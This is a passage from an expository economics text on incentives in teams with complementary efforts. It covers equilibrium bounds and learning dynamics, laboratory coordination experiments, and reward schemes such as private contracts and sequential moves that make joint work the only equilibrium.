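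The basic idea is Samuelson's correspondence principle, which uses the stability of an equilibrium to determine which way it moves when a parameter changes. *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (Echenique, 2004) also proves a partial converse: under additional regularity conditions, an equilibrium that rises with the parameter is stable. *A correspondence principle for cooperative differential equations* (Kwong, 2014) shows similarly that when players adjust continuously over time, every equilibrium that attracts all nearby paths must move in the direction of the change.

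### Jumps and persistence

At a bonus of 0.0625, the lowest and middle equilibria merge. Above that, full effort is the only equilibrium, so a team that had settled at the lowest one raises its effort from about 0.06 to 1. Cutting the bonus back to 0.04 restores the two lower equilibria, but the team stays at full effort because that is still the best reply to a partner working at full effort. Full effort remains an equilibrium even if a charge of up to 0.5 per unit of effort replaces the bonus.

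A temporary bonus has this effect only if it lasts long enough. Suppose the team starts at an effort of 0.01, the bonus rises from 0.04 to 0.07, and both members reply once a week to the previous week's efforts. Effort reaches 0.061 after five weeks, 0.112 after ten, 0.164 after twelve and 1 after sixteen. If the bonus returns to 0.04 after ten weeks, effort is still below the middle equilibrium of 0.16 and falls back to 0.01. If it returns after twelve, effort is already above 0.16 and keeps rising to 1. Two teams with the same current pay can therefore exert very different effort because their past pay differed.

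### Dividing a fixed total

The theorem does not apply directly when a team redistributes a fixed total of shares, because giving one member a larger share raises that member's return to effort but lowers another's.

Take the team that produces 2√(e₁·e₂), with an effort cost of ½eᵢ² each, and let the shares be θ₁ and θ₂. In the equilibrium with positive effort, the first-order conditions are e₁³ = θ₁²·e₂ and e₂³ = θ₂²·e₁. Solving them gives

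e₁ = θ₁^(3/4)·θ₂^(1/4) and e₂ = θ₂^(3/4)·θ₁^(1/4).

If an outsider pays for an increase in θ₁, so that θ₂ stays the same, both efforts rise, as the theorem predicts. If member 2 pays for it, the results are different:

| Member 1's share | Member 1's effort | Member 2's effort | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

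Member 2 works less whenever member 1's share rises. Once member 1's share is above 0.75, further increases make member 1 work less too, because the drop in member 2's effort reduces the return to member 1's effort by more than the larger share raises it.

In larger teams, members with different roles complement one another to different degrees, so equal equity shares may not be best. Dasaratha and colleagues find that the best allocation can give some members no equity. In the best allocation, any two members who receive equity either complement each other directly or both complement some third member who also receives it.

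### Larger teams

If everyone receives an equal share, adding a member to a team of n reduces each share from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), which weakens incentives. But the new member's work may also make the others more productive.

Adams (2002), in *Does Size Really Matter?*, examines the claim that effort in an equal partnership falls as the number of partners grows. He shows that this depends on the production function, and that effort can rise with team size if efforts are complementary. One way to see how is to take an output of

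(e₁^ρ + … + eₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1,

where ρ now measures how easily efforts replace one another, as in the earlier constant-elasticity family. When everyone works equally hard, an extra unit of one member's effort adds n^(1/ρ − 1) to output. The member receives 1/n of that, so the private return to effort is

n^(1/ρ − 2).

Doubling the team halves each member's marginal return to effort when ρ = 1, where output is total effort. It leaves the return unchanged when ρ = ½ and doubles it when ρ = ⅓. If the marginal cost of effort is proportional to effort and nobody reaches full capacity, equilibrium effort changes in the same proportion as the return.

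This increase depends on how fast output grows with team size, as well as on complementarity. When ρ is ⅓, doubling the team while each person works equally hard multiplies output by eight. Suppose instead that output is n times the constant-elasticity average of the efforts, so that doubling the team only doubles output. The efforts are still complements for any ρ below 1, but the private return is now 1/n whatever ρ is, and effort falls as the team grows. To predict how team size affects effort, we therefore need to know how much a new member adds to the others' productivity, as well as whether the efforts are complements.

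### Bounds and behaviour

The theorem describes how the bounds on equilibrium effort move, but not which equilibrium a team plays before or after a change. When the bonus rises from 0.04 to 0.0525, the theorem does not rule out a move from full effort to the new lowest equilibrium of 0.0225. Echenique's result makes such a fall unlikely for a team that adjusts gradually from its old equilibrium, but it doesn't help much in comparing two separate teams with different pay. A change cannot reduce equilibrium effort if the new lowest equilibrium is at or above the old highest one, as it is when the bonus rises above 0.0625. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the bounds can be too wide to help, since the lowest and highest possible efforts may both be equilibria.

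An experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, used a game with bounds this wide. Groups of four students played the employees of a firm for thirty rounds. In each round they chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5·(own effort) + B·(lowest effort in the group),

where B is a bonus rate. At every rate in the experiment, from 6 to 14, each of the five common effort levels is an equilibrium. Raising the rate moves neither the equilibria nor the best replies to known efforts. It does reduce the risk of trying to lead the others upward. Moving from 0 to 10 pays off on average if the chance that all three colleagues follow is above 5/B, or 83 per cent at a rate of 6 and 36 per cent at a rate of 14.

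The rate was 6 for the first ten rounds, and in round ten the minimum effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 groups. The rate then rose to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the groups, and 33 of these had a higher minimum effort ten rounds later. In a control treatment where the rate stayed at 6, the average minimum did not increase. Larger raises worked no better than small ones. Among groups stuck at 0, all four employees reached 40 in 8 of 14 groups after a raise to 8 or 10, and in 7 of 24 after a raise to 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal for employees to change together, which would explain why its size mattered little.

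For some groups, the experimenters later cut the rate from 14 to 10 or back to 6. The average minimum effort rose slightly further after the cut to 10. It fell sharply after the cut to 6, though not to its original level. In 10 of the 19 groups that faced a cut, the minimum effort nine rounds after the cut was the same as just before it.

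## Which equilibrium does a team reach?

The equilibrium a team reaches can depend on where its members start and how they learn from one another. Suppose that in the team with equilibria at 0.01, 0.16 and 1, each member replies in every round to the partner's previous effort. Their efforts fall to 0.01 if both start at 0.10, but rise to 1 if both start at 0.20.

| Round | Both start at 0.10 | Both start at 0.20 |
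|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.442 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 1 |

### Best-reply dynamics

This process is called best-reply dynamics, and Cournot used it in 1838 to study competing firms. As Vives and Vravosinos explain, Vives showed in 1990 that in a supermodular game with continuous payoffs, efforts can keep moving in one direction until they reach an equilibrium, as they do from zero or full effort. If every member's first reply is at or below their starting effort, efforts never rise afterwards, and if every first reply is at or above it, they never fall.

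If one member starts above 0.16 and the other below it, the outcome depends on how they adjust. Suppose member 1 starts at 0.10 and member 2 at 0.20. If they take turns and member 1 moves first, she replies to 0.20 and both efforts rise to 1. If member 2 moves first, he replies to 0.10 and both efforts fall to 0.01. Neary's equilibrium envelope describes the same dependence on the order of moves when each person has two actions. If both members reply at once, each switches between the two columns of the table every round. Their efforts end up alternating between 0.01 and 1 forever, with one member at 1 whenever the other is at 0.01.

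Milgrom and Roberts object to best-reply dynamics because the players' forecasts can be regularly and predictably wrong without the players ever noticing. In fictitious play, an alternative that Brown proposed in 1951, each player replies to everything the others have done so far, giving every past round equal weight. In the running example, only the partner's average effort matters, because a member's payoff is linear in the partner's effort. From the same start of 0.10 and 0.20, the members' average efforts are about 0.165 and 0.139 after one round of replies, and about 0.153 and 0.149 after two. Both averages are then below 0.16, and they fall slowly to 0.01.

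The same team with the same starting efforts can therefore reach the highest equilibrium, the lowest one or none at all.

### What adaptive learning rules out

Milgrom and Roberts proved a result that covers all these processes. They call an effort justified if no other effort would have done better against every combination of efforts in the range of the others' recent play. A learning process is adaptive if, whatever date we count as the start of "recent", players eventually choose only efforts within the range of justified ones. Best-reply dynamics, fictitious play and Bayesian learning are all adaptive.

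In a supermodular game, justified efforts range from the smallest best reply to the lowest recent efforts up to the largest best reply to the highest recent efforts. So from some date on, every effort lies between the smallest best reply to zero effort and the largest best reply to full effort. Applying the same reasoning from that date on narrows the range again, just as repeatedly removing dominated efforts does, and in the long run the ends of the range approach the lowest and highest equilibria.

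Milgrom and Roberts note that the result also applies to players who don't know the other players' payoffs, or even how many other players there are, but experiment with strategies and keep whichever does best on average. The only exceptions are isolated rounds in which a player is experimenting.

If there is only one equilibrium, the theorem implies that every adaptive process leads to it. In the team whose best reply is 0.2 + 0.6eⱼ, that equilibrium is 0.5. But in the running example, the theorem rules out only efforts below 0.01 in the long run. It doesn't guarantee that the members reach an equilibrium, since they may alternate forever between 0.01 and 1.

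Requiring stability rules out a few more equilibria. A small disturbance moves the team away from the equilibrium at 0.16, and mixed equilibria tend to be unstable too. Vives and Vravosinos cite a proof by Echenique and Edlin (2004) that in strictly supermodular games, any equilibrium in which at least two players randomise is unstable under a broad class of learning processes. In the work-or-shirk team with a reward of 1,000 and a cost of 300, each member works with probability ⅓ in the mixed equilibrium. A member who thinks the colleague is even slightly more likely than that to work will certainly work, which makes the colleague more willing to work too. This leaves the two equilibria without randomisation, and the theory of learning does not determine which one the team reaches.

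An analyst can use the bounds without knowing which equilibrium people will reach. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, chooses whom to target with a policy by maximising welfare in the worst equilibrium. Wang applied the method to data on microfinance take-up in 43 Indian villages and found complementarities between households' decisions in 16 of them. In those 16, estimated welfare was higher in the worst equilibrium under Wang's policy than in the best equilibrium under the lender's own choice of households. This comparison comes from an estimated model, not a field trial.

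In *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (2004), Chen and Gazzale tested in the laboratory whether supermodularity helps people converge to equilibrium. They used a game designed to deal with externalities, which becomes supermodular when one parameter reaches a threshold. Play converged significantly better in games that were supermodular or nearly so than in games far below the threshold. Moving the parameter from just below the threshold to the threshold made no significant difference, and neither did moving it far beyond. This fits the theory, in which supermodularity is sufficient but not necessary for good convergence.

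### Large groups and pairs

In the minimum-effort game, the lowest and highest available efforts are both equilibria, so any play falls within the theory's bounds. Experiments with this game therefore cannot test those bounds, but they can show which efforts people choose when the theory rules none out.

The best-known experiment is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives a detailed account of it. Students at Texas A&M University chose efforts from 1 to 7 without communicating, and in each round a student earned, in dollars,

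0.60 + 0.20·(lowest effort in the group) − 0.10·(own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if all chose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the students normally learned only the lowest effort in their group.

The same students played several treatments in sequence. In one, the cost of effort was zero, so choosing 7 was at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others did.

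| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | $0.10 | 72% at effort 1 within ten rounds |
| 14 to 16 people | $0 | 96% at effort 7 by the fifth round |
| 14 to 16 people, cost restored | $0.10 | 84% at effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner every round | $0.10 | no clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | $0.10 | 90% at effort 7 within seven rounds |

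The large groups' first efforts varied widely and then fell quickly. The students evidently understood the game, since nearly all chose 7 when effort was free. Yet the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium don't distinguish between the seven equilibria that exist when effort is costly. The one theory that does, by Harsanyi and Selten, selects the equilibrium at 7 because it is best for everybody.

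Order theory also does not predict the effect of the cost of effort. Everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium when effort is free, because nobody can raise the minimum alone. The lowest and highest equilibria are therefore the same in both treatments.

Group size matters because extra effort is wasted unless everyone else matches it. A student who raises effort from 1 to 2 gains $0.10 if all the others do the same and loses $0.10 otherwise, so the move raises expected earnings only if the chance that they all do is above one half. In a pair, the partner must therefore be more than 50 per cent likely to move, while in a group of fifteen, if the others decide independently, each of the fourteen must be more than 95 per cent likely to.

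Crawford explains the results by adaptation in the style of evolutionary biology, in which people drift towards whatever has been paying best. In his simplified game, people choose an effort of 1 or 2 and earn twice the lowest effort in their group, minus their own effort. If they meet in random pairs, an effort of 2 pays better as long as fewer than half the population choose 1, so either convention can survive a few deviations. If the whole population plays together, high effort is still an equilibrium, but it can't survive even one deviation, because once one person chooses 1, an effort of 2 earns 0 and an effort of 1 earns 1.

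Fixed pairs did better than this kind of adaptation predicts. The best reply to a partner's last effort is to match it, so a pair that only did this could never rise above the higher of its two starting efforts. Crawford suggests that repeated play matters because a student who keeps the same partner can choose a high effort now to encourage the partner to follow later.

In a companion experiment published in 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made pay depend on the median effort instead of the minimum. Payoffs rose with the median and fell with the distance between a student's own effort and the median. Groups of nine almost always settled at their first-round median within five or ten rounds, and that median differed between groups. But the large minimum-effort groups fell to the lowest effort wherever they started. A group's starting point therefore determines which equilibrium it reaches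 in some games and hardly matters in others.

### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, varied the cost of effort without changing the equilibria. Each of two players chose any effort from 110 to 170 and received the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus their own effort times its unit cost, c. For any c between 0 and 1, the best reply is to match the partner's effort, so best-reply dynamics predict the same behaviour at every such cost.

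Goeree and Holt ran three sessions with a cost of ¼ and three with a cost of ¾. In each session, ten students played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners. Efforts were similar at both costs in the first round but had clearly separated by the fifth. In the last three rounds the average effort was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. Every choice at the low cost was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every choice at the high cost was below it.

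All three low-cost sessions had higher average efforts than any high-cost session. This would happen by chance one time in twenty, which is about as strong as the evidence could be with only three sessions at each cost. In two more sessions, which ran for twenty rounds, average efforts got no closer to the limits of 110 and 170 after the first six or seven rounds.

The comparative-statics theorem allows this result but doesn't predict it, because the change in cost moves neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium.

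### Noisy choice

A model that allows for mistakes can explain the effect of cost, because the cost determines which mistakes lose more. A player who chooses one unit more than the partner loses c, and one who chooses one unit less loses 1 − c. When c is ¼, a player loses a third as much by aiming too high as by aiming too low, so a player who is unsure of the partner's effort does better to aim high. When c is ¾, the losses are reversed and the player does better to aim low.

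In a logit equilibrium, players choose better efforts more often but not always. The probability density f(e) of choosing effort e is proportional to exp(π(e)/μ), where π(e) is the expected payoff given how the others choose, and μ measures the amount of noise. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives f′/f = π′/μ. Let F(e) be the probability that the partner chooses at most e. One more unit of effort raises the minimum with probability 1 − F(e) and costs c, so

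μ·f′(e) = f(e)·(1 − F(e) − c).

The density rises while 1 − F(e) is above c and falls after that. The most common effort therefore exceeds three quarters of all choices when the cost is ¼, but only one quarter when the cost is ¾. In a group of n, extra effort raises the minimum only if everyone else is choosing more, so (1 − F)ⁿ⁻¹ replaces 1 − F. With fifteen people and a cost of ½, only about 5 per cent of choices lie below the most common effort, which puts it close to the bottom of the range.

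Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, proved that this equilibrium is unique, even though the game without noise has a continuum of equilibria. They also found where it goes as the noise disappears. The answer depends on the function

V = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c·(e₁ + … + eₙ),

which changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes effort. Up to a constant factor, it is the sum used earlier to prove that teams with fixed shares have an equilibrium. When everyone chooses e, V equals (1 − nc)·e. It is largest at the highest effort if nc is below 1 and at the lowest effort if nc is above 1. As the noise vanishes, play concentrates at whichever of the two maximises V. With only two effort levels, global games give the same threshold.

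In Van Huyck and colleagues' game, a unit of effort costs $0.10 and a unit of the minimum is worth $0.20, so c = 0.10/0.20 = ½.

| Experiment | n | c | nc | Efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck and colleagues, large groups | 14–16 | ½ | 7–8 | fell to the bottom |
| The same, free effort | 14–16 | 0 | 0 | almost all at the top |
| The same, changing pairs | 2 | ½ | 1 | no clear trend |
| Goeree and Holt, pairs | 2 | ¼ | 0.5 | rose |
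| The same | 2 | ¾ | 1.5 | fell |
| Goeree and Holt, groups of three | 3 | 1/10 | 0.3 | rose |
| The same | 3 | ½ | 1.5 | fell |

The changing pairs, whose efforts drifted without a trend, were exactly at the threshold. The groups of three also show that larger groups need not do worse if the cost of effort is low enough, although Goeree and Holt ran only one session at each of those two costs.

The model also makes numerical predictions. Goeree and Holt estimated the noise parameter μ from the pairs' last three rounds and obtained 7.4. With that value, the model gives average efforts of 154 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, against observed averages of 159 and 126. This is a weak test because μ was fitted to the same data, so they also used the estimate to predict efforts in new games with three players. At a cost of ½, the prediction of 129 was close. At a cost of 1/10, the model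 predicted 154, but the noise disappeared after the seventh round and everybody settled at the upper limit of 170.

When the three players' pay depended on the median effort, average efforts again fell with the cost:

| Cost c | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 (two sessions) |
| 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The model predicts averages better than it predicts single sessions. In one of the high-cost sessions with pairs, early efforts were unusually low and the final average was only 112, compared with 131 and 135 in the other two. Goeree and Holt attribute this to pessimistic beliefs after a bad start. An equilibrium model that predicts one distribution for each cost cannot account for such dependence on history.

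A companion article, *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004), describes how people might reach such an equilibrium without calculating it. Players gradually move their efforts in whichever direction raises their expected payoff, with random errors. The process is stable in every game that has a function like V, which includes teams with fixed, positive shares, whether or not their efforts are complements. The explanation therefore depends on the size of gains and losses, which the theory of order ignores, and not on complementarity itself.

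### Escaping low effort

The threshold nc = 1 does not correctly predict the results of Brandts and Cooper's experiment on raising the bonus for groups of four. With the payoffs given earlier, c is 5/B at a bonus rate of B, so nc is 20/B, which falls from 3.3 at the original rate of 6 to 1.4 at the highest rate of 14. Because nc stays above 1, the model with little noise predicts the lowest effort at every rate. Yet in most groups, the minimum effort rose after the bonus was raised.

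Brandts and Cooper tried to reproduce their data with a noisy-choice equilibrium and with two models of learning, one of which included some forward-looking players. None of the three reproduced the strong response to a raise. In the simulations, players who didn't respond at first tended to keep their efforts low, which brought the group's effort back down. In the experiment, many participants who held back at first increased their efforts a few rounds later, once they had seen others do so.

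A few people had to take the lead. In all 38 groups that were stuck at zero before a raise, at least one member immediately increased their effort by two or more of the five levels. Groups with more of these members tended to have a higher minimum ten rounds later, although this narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. The number of members who increased their effort at all made no clear difference. Delaying the raise by ten rounds slightly weakened its effect, because the members who led gave up sooner when the others didn't follow.

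Falls in effort spread in a similar way. After ten groups had their rate cut from 14 back to 6, at least one member in six of them dropped below the group's previous minimum. In four of those six, others then cut their efforts and the group settled at a lower level. In the other two, the rest held steady and whoever had dropped came back up.

Choosing 20 after ten rounds in which the minimum was zero makes sense as an attempt to change what the others will do next, though it is not a best reply to recent play. Participants in this experiment could see all four efforts after each round, so the others could notice such an attempt even if the minimum stayed at zero. Brandts and Cooper report that groups recovered much less often in related sessions where people saw only the minimum. The theorem on adaptive learning doesn't explain this behaviour, but it isn't contradicted by it either, since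 the theorem restricts only long-run behaviour and would allow any outcome in this game anyway.

### Choosing partners

Low effort in large groups is much less common when members can choose whom to work with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, studied groups of 8 and 24 over thirty rounds, using rescaled payoffs from Van Huyck and colleagues. In the half of the treatments where everyone had to work with everyone else, groups of 8 sometimes coordinated on the highest effort, but groups of 24 never did. Efforts fell over time in both group sizes.

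In the other treatments, two people worked together only if both agreed. Each person's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their own partners and themselves, and was proportional to the number of partners:

(number of partners)/(n − 1) × [20·(lowest effort) − 10·(own effort) + 60].

In both group sizes, participants quickly reached the outcome in which everybody chose 7 and worked with everybody else, and they stayed there. In their 2016 published version, Riedl and colleagues report that welfare was about 50 per cent higher with partner choice than without it.

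The mechanism was exclusion. In early rounds high performers refused to work with low performers, who responded by raising their efforts, and exclusion eventually became unnecessary. For example, suppose that 23 people in a group of 24 choose an effort of 7 and one chooses 1. If the 23 keep the low performer, each of them earns 10 points. If they all exclude that person, each has 22 of a possible 23 partners and earns 22/23 of 130, or about 124. The excluded person earns nothing, but can earn 130 by choosing 7 and being let back in.

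As Riedl and colleagues point out, partner choice greatly increases the number of equilibria, because the group can also split into separate circles, each with its own common effort. That increase alone would have suggested the opposite result, but partner choice helped people who wanted to work hard, since they no longer had to trust everybody at once. In further treatments, Riedl and colleagues found that partner choice helped even when exclusion did little material harm to the person excluded, so the threat of losing money cannot be the whole explanation.

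A later experiment, *Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020), suggests that free choice of partners also lets people who work hard find one another. But in star-shaped networks, where one person is linked to all the others, free choice made the network less centralised, which weakened the central person's ability to coordinate the rest.

Members who cannot leave a group may be able to punish one another instead. In *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2012), participants saw everyone's efforts and could then give up some of their own earnings to reduce a colleague's by twice as much. Most groups had coordinated poorly before punishment was allowed, and their efficiency rose substantially afterward.

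Groups can also start small and add members slowly, as in a 2006 experiment by Roberto Weber that Riedl and colleagues describe. Groups of up to nine reliably stayed above the lowest effort, though they seldom reached the highest. About a third of the groups that grew to twelve were occasionally fully efficient. Growing slowly doesn't change the equilibria for a group of twelve, but each newcomer joins people who have already learned to rely on one another.

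## Can pay, timing or information remove the low-effort equilibrium?

An employer can remove the low-effort equilibrium by paying more, by letting some members see others' efforts before choosing their own, or by controlling what members know. Higher pay is the most direct method, but it can be expensive and can reward identical members very differently.

### Permitting joint work and guaranteeing it

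The earlier two-member project succeeds with probability 10, 30 or 80 per cent when zero, one or two members work, and here working costs each member 1. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and promises each member a reward if it does. The employer keeps the rest of the output, whereas in Holmstrom's theorem the members must divide all of it among themselves.

Each member needs a reward of 2 to work if the colleague works, and 5 if the colleague shirks. If each is offered 2, joint work and joint shirking are both equilibria. Economists call this partial implementation, because the outcome the employer wants is an equilibrium but may not be the only one. Under unique implementation, it is the only one.

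To rule out joint shirking, the employer must offer at least one member more than 5. Rewards just above 5 and 2 are enough. The first member works whatever the other does, and the second works because the first does. The promised rewards then add up to just over 7 instead of 4, and the expected payment, at an 80 per cent chance of success, rises from 3.2 to 5.6. Equal rewards would have to exceed 5 each, for a total of 10. (From here on, a reward "of 5" means one very slightly above 5, and similarly for other amounts.)

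### Why identical members get different pay

For n identical members with complementary efforts, let pₖ again be the probability of success with k workers, and c the cost of working. The cheapest public scheme puts the members in some order and promises the k-th member

c/(pₖ − pₖ₋₁).

The first member then works whatever the others do, the second works because the first does, and so on down the order.

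No cheaper set of public rewards works. If everyone working is the only equilibrium, then nobody working is not one, so some member must gain by starting alone, which takes a reward of at least c/(p₁ − p₀). That member working alone isn't an equilibrium either. Since that member doesn't want to stop, another must want to start, which takes a reward of at least c/(p₂ − p₁). The same reasoning applies to each further member until everyone works.

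The formula is the basis of the best-known result in this area. *Incentives and Discrimination*, a 2003 discussion paper by Winter published as an article in 2004, shows that the cheapest scheme may have to pay members differently even when they are identical and all do the same thing. All their rewards must differ if and only if each additional worker contributes more than the one before. If each contributes less, a member is hardest to motivate when everybody else works. The reward needed in that case is the same for everyone, and it is enough in all other cases.

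In the earlier example where each member has a separate task that succeeds half the time without their work, three members with a cost of 1 would receive rewards of 8, 4 and 2, in any order. In lecture slides on the article, Winter (2024) changes the costs to 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The rewards barely change, to 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, but the member with the lowest cost now has to receive the highest reward, because that cost is multiplied by the largest factor. With five identical members, the rewards are 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 62, compared with 10 under partial implementation.

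Equal pay can be optimal when members differ by the right amount. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) gives an example with two members whose tasks succeed with probability ½ and ⅔ if they shirk. The first member's work matters more, so under partial implementation that member needs a reward of only 2, while the other needs 3. But the first member also needs 3 to work even if the colleague shirks, so the cheapest scheme that guarantees joint work pays both 3.

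An employer may also be able to redesign the work. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, describes two consultants preparing an analysis and a report, where the chance of success equals the completed share of the less complete task. If each takes one task, a consultant who works alone achieves nothing, and no reward could make either go first. If each does half of both tasks, one worker gives a 50 per cent chance of success and two give certainty, so a reward of twice the cost is enough for each. Hatakeyama proves that an employer who can choose freely among a wide range of technologies does best with one in which each worker in the order adds the same amount to the chance of success, and then pays identical members equally. This is because the total reward is a sum of terms c/(pₖ − pₖ₋₁), which is smallest when the differences are equal. In the running example, chances of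 10, 45 and 80 per cent would reduce the total from 7 to 5.71.

### Private contracts and uncertain ranks

*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that an employer can make the same saving without changing the technology, by keeping contracts private. Each member then knows their own reward but not the other's.

Suppose member 1 is offered a reward of either 5 or 2, with equal probability, and member 2 knows only these odds. Member 1 certainly works at 5, so member 2 knows that member 1 works with probability at least ½. Member 2's work therefore adds at least ½·0.5 + ½·0.2 = 0.35 to the chance of success, and a reward of 1/0.35, or about 2.86, is enough to make member 2 work. Since member 2 works, member 1 also works at a reward of 2. The average total reward is 3.5 + 2.86 = 6.36, less than 7.

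The saving arises because the first bit of reassurance lowers the required reward the most. If a member thinks the colleague will work with probability q, the required reward is 1/(0.2 + 0.3q). It falls by 2.14 as q rises from 0 to ½, but by only 0.86 as q rises from ½ to 1. Giving both members some reassurance is therefore cheaper than giving one complete reassurance and the other none.

To give both of them the same reassurance, the employer can use numbers:

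1. The employer secretly draws a whole number from 1 to m, with every number equally likely, and picks one of the two members at random as the leader.
2. The leader learns the number drawn, and the other member learns the next number up. Neither learns who is the leader.
3. A member with the number 1 receives an offer of 5, a member with m + 1 receives an offer of 2, and everyone else receives an offer of 2.86.

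A member with the number 1 works whatever the colleague does. A member with the number 2 thinks it equally likely that the colleague has 1 or 3, and a colleague with 1 certainly works, so a reward of 2.86 is enough to make the member work. A member with the number 3 can then count on a colleague with 2 to work, and the same reasoning applies up to the number m + 1. The rewards of 5 and 2 become rare as m grows, so the average total reward falls from 5.84 with m = 10 to 5.73 with m = 100.

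| Scheme | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work is one of two equilibria | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Only equilibrium, private contracts | almost always 2.86 each | just over 5.71 |
| Only equilibrium, public contracts | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| Only equilibrium, equal public contracts | 5 and 5 | 10 |

For n identical members, the private reward approaches n·c/(pₙ − p₀). This reward puts a member exactly at the global-games cutoff, because members are equally unsure of their rank in both models. In the five-member example, the total falls from 62 to about 26. Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind costs less, and that any scheme that costs close to the minimum must pay identical members almost the same.

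Small differences between members no longer cause large differences in pay either. In the two-member example, the employer does best by keeping ranks uncertain unless one member's cost is more than 6.25 times the other's. Members with higher costs receive higher rewards, though not in proportion to their costs.

### What the saving depends on

The scheme fails if members can prove to each other what they have been promised. If two members show each other offers of 2.86, both know that neither has an offer of 5, so joint shirking is an equilibrium again. Halac and colleagues show more generally that if members can prove what their contracts say, the employer cannot count on doing better than with public contracts. They suggest this may help explain why many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay.

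The employer must also be able to commit to the draw. The members' reasoning starts from the rare offer of 5, and an employer who could leave that offer out unnoticed would save money. The members must also follow up to 101 steps of reasoning when m is 100, so the theoretical minimum may be hard to approach in practice.

Two other assumptions strongly affect the result. If a project can succeed to different degrees, the employer may do better by telling members something about their ranks. If members need not know even their own reward before they work, the cost can fall almost to that of partial implementation. For example, the employer could offer each member 5 with an independent probability of 1 per cent. A member without this offer receives 200 if the colleague has it, and nothing otherwise. That member expects 200 × 0.01 = 2 and works, because a colleague with the offer of 5 is certain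 to work. The average total is about 4.06, but almost everyone who works on a successful project gets nothing. Halac and colleagues say this version may be unrealistic.

### Acting in turn

Working backwards in two stages shows that, with rewards of 2 each, joint shirking disappears if member 2 sees whether member 1 has worked before deciding whether to work.

1. If member 1 has worked, member 2's work adds 0.5 to the chance of success, which is worth 1, so member 2 works. If member 1 has shirked, it adds only 0.2, worth 0.4, and member 2 shirks.
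2. Member 1 can therefore choose between joint work, which gives 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, and joint shirking, which gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Member 1 works.

Member 1 would work for even less, a reward of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, because working also persuades member 2 to work and so raises the chance of success from 10 to 80 per cent. The total of 3.43 is lower than the 4 needed under partial implementation when both members choose at once. In the three-member example with rewards of 8, 4 and 2, the same reasoning gives rewards of 1.14, 1.33 and 2 for the first, second and third members to act. *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (Winter, 2006) finds the lowest rewards for several versions of this problem.

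The argument assumes that member 2 responds sensibly to whatever member 1 does. If member 2 could commit to shirking regardless, member 1 would shirk too. But once member 1 has worked, member 2 would be worse off carrying out that threat than working.

Team members can benefit from seeing each other's effort without acting in a strict sequence. *Peer Transparency in Teams* (Bag and Pepito, 2012) studies two people with complementary efforts who can invest in a joint project in each of two rounds. Several equilibria can arise if they don't see each other's first-round effort, and seeing it eliminates the worse ones. When full cooperation depends on this visibility, neither person puts in the maximum effort in the first round, so cooperation builds up gradually.

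*Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion for larger organisations. It models who can see whose effort as a network, and shows that when members' efforts are complements, incentives cost less the more members can see of each other's effort. Hiding pay and revealing effort can therefore each save an employer money. But effort is often hard to see, and people who have to do their tasks at the same time can't respond to each other's effort.

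### Choosing what members know

Even if rewards are fixed and members act at the same time, an employer may be able to influence members through what they know about the project. Let x again be the cost of working divided by the reward, and suppose that half of projects are easy, with x = 0.1, and half are hard, with x = 0.7. With the same chances of success as before, members who know x always work on easy projects, because x is below 0.2, and never on hard ones, because x is above 0.5.

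If they know nothing about the project, they go by the average x of 0.4, at which joint work and joint shirking are both equilibria. An employer who plans for the lower equilibrium must then expect no work. The employer can do better by publicly announcing "go" for every easy project and one hard project in five. The average x after "go" is then 0.2, and working is dominant if the share of hard projects is slightly lower.

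Private messages do better still. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) works out what a designer can achieve by choosing what each person learns. Each person has two actions, and the designer expects the players to reach the lowest equilibrium. The key condition, called sequential obedience, is that the players can be put in an order, possibly a random one, such that each would choose the high action while counting on nobody but the earlier players to do the same.

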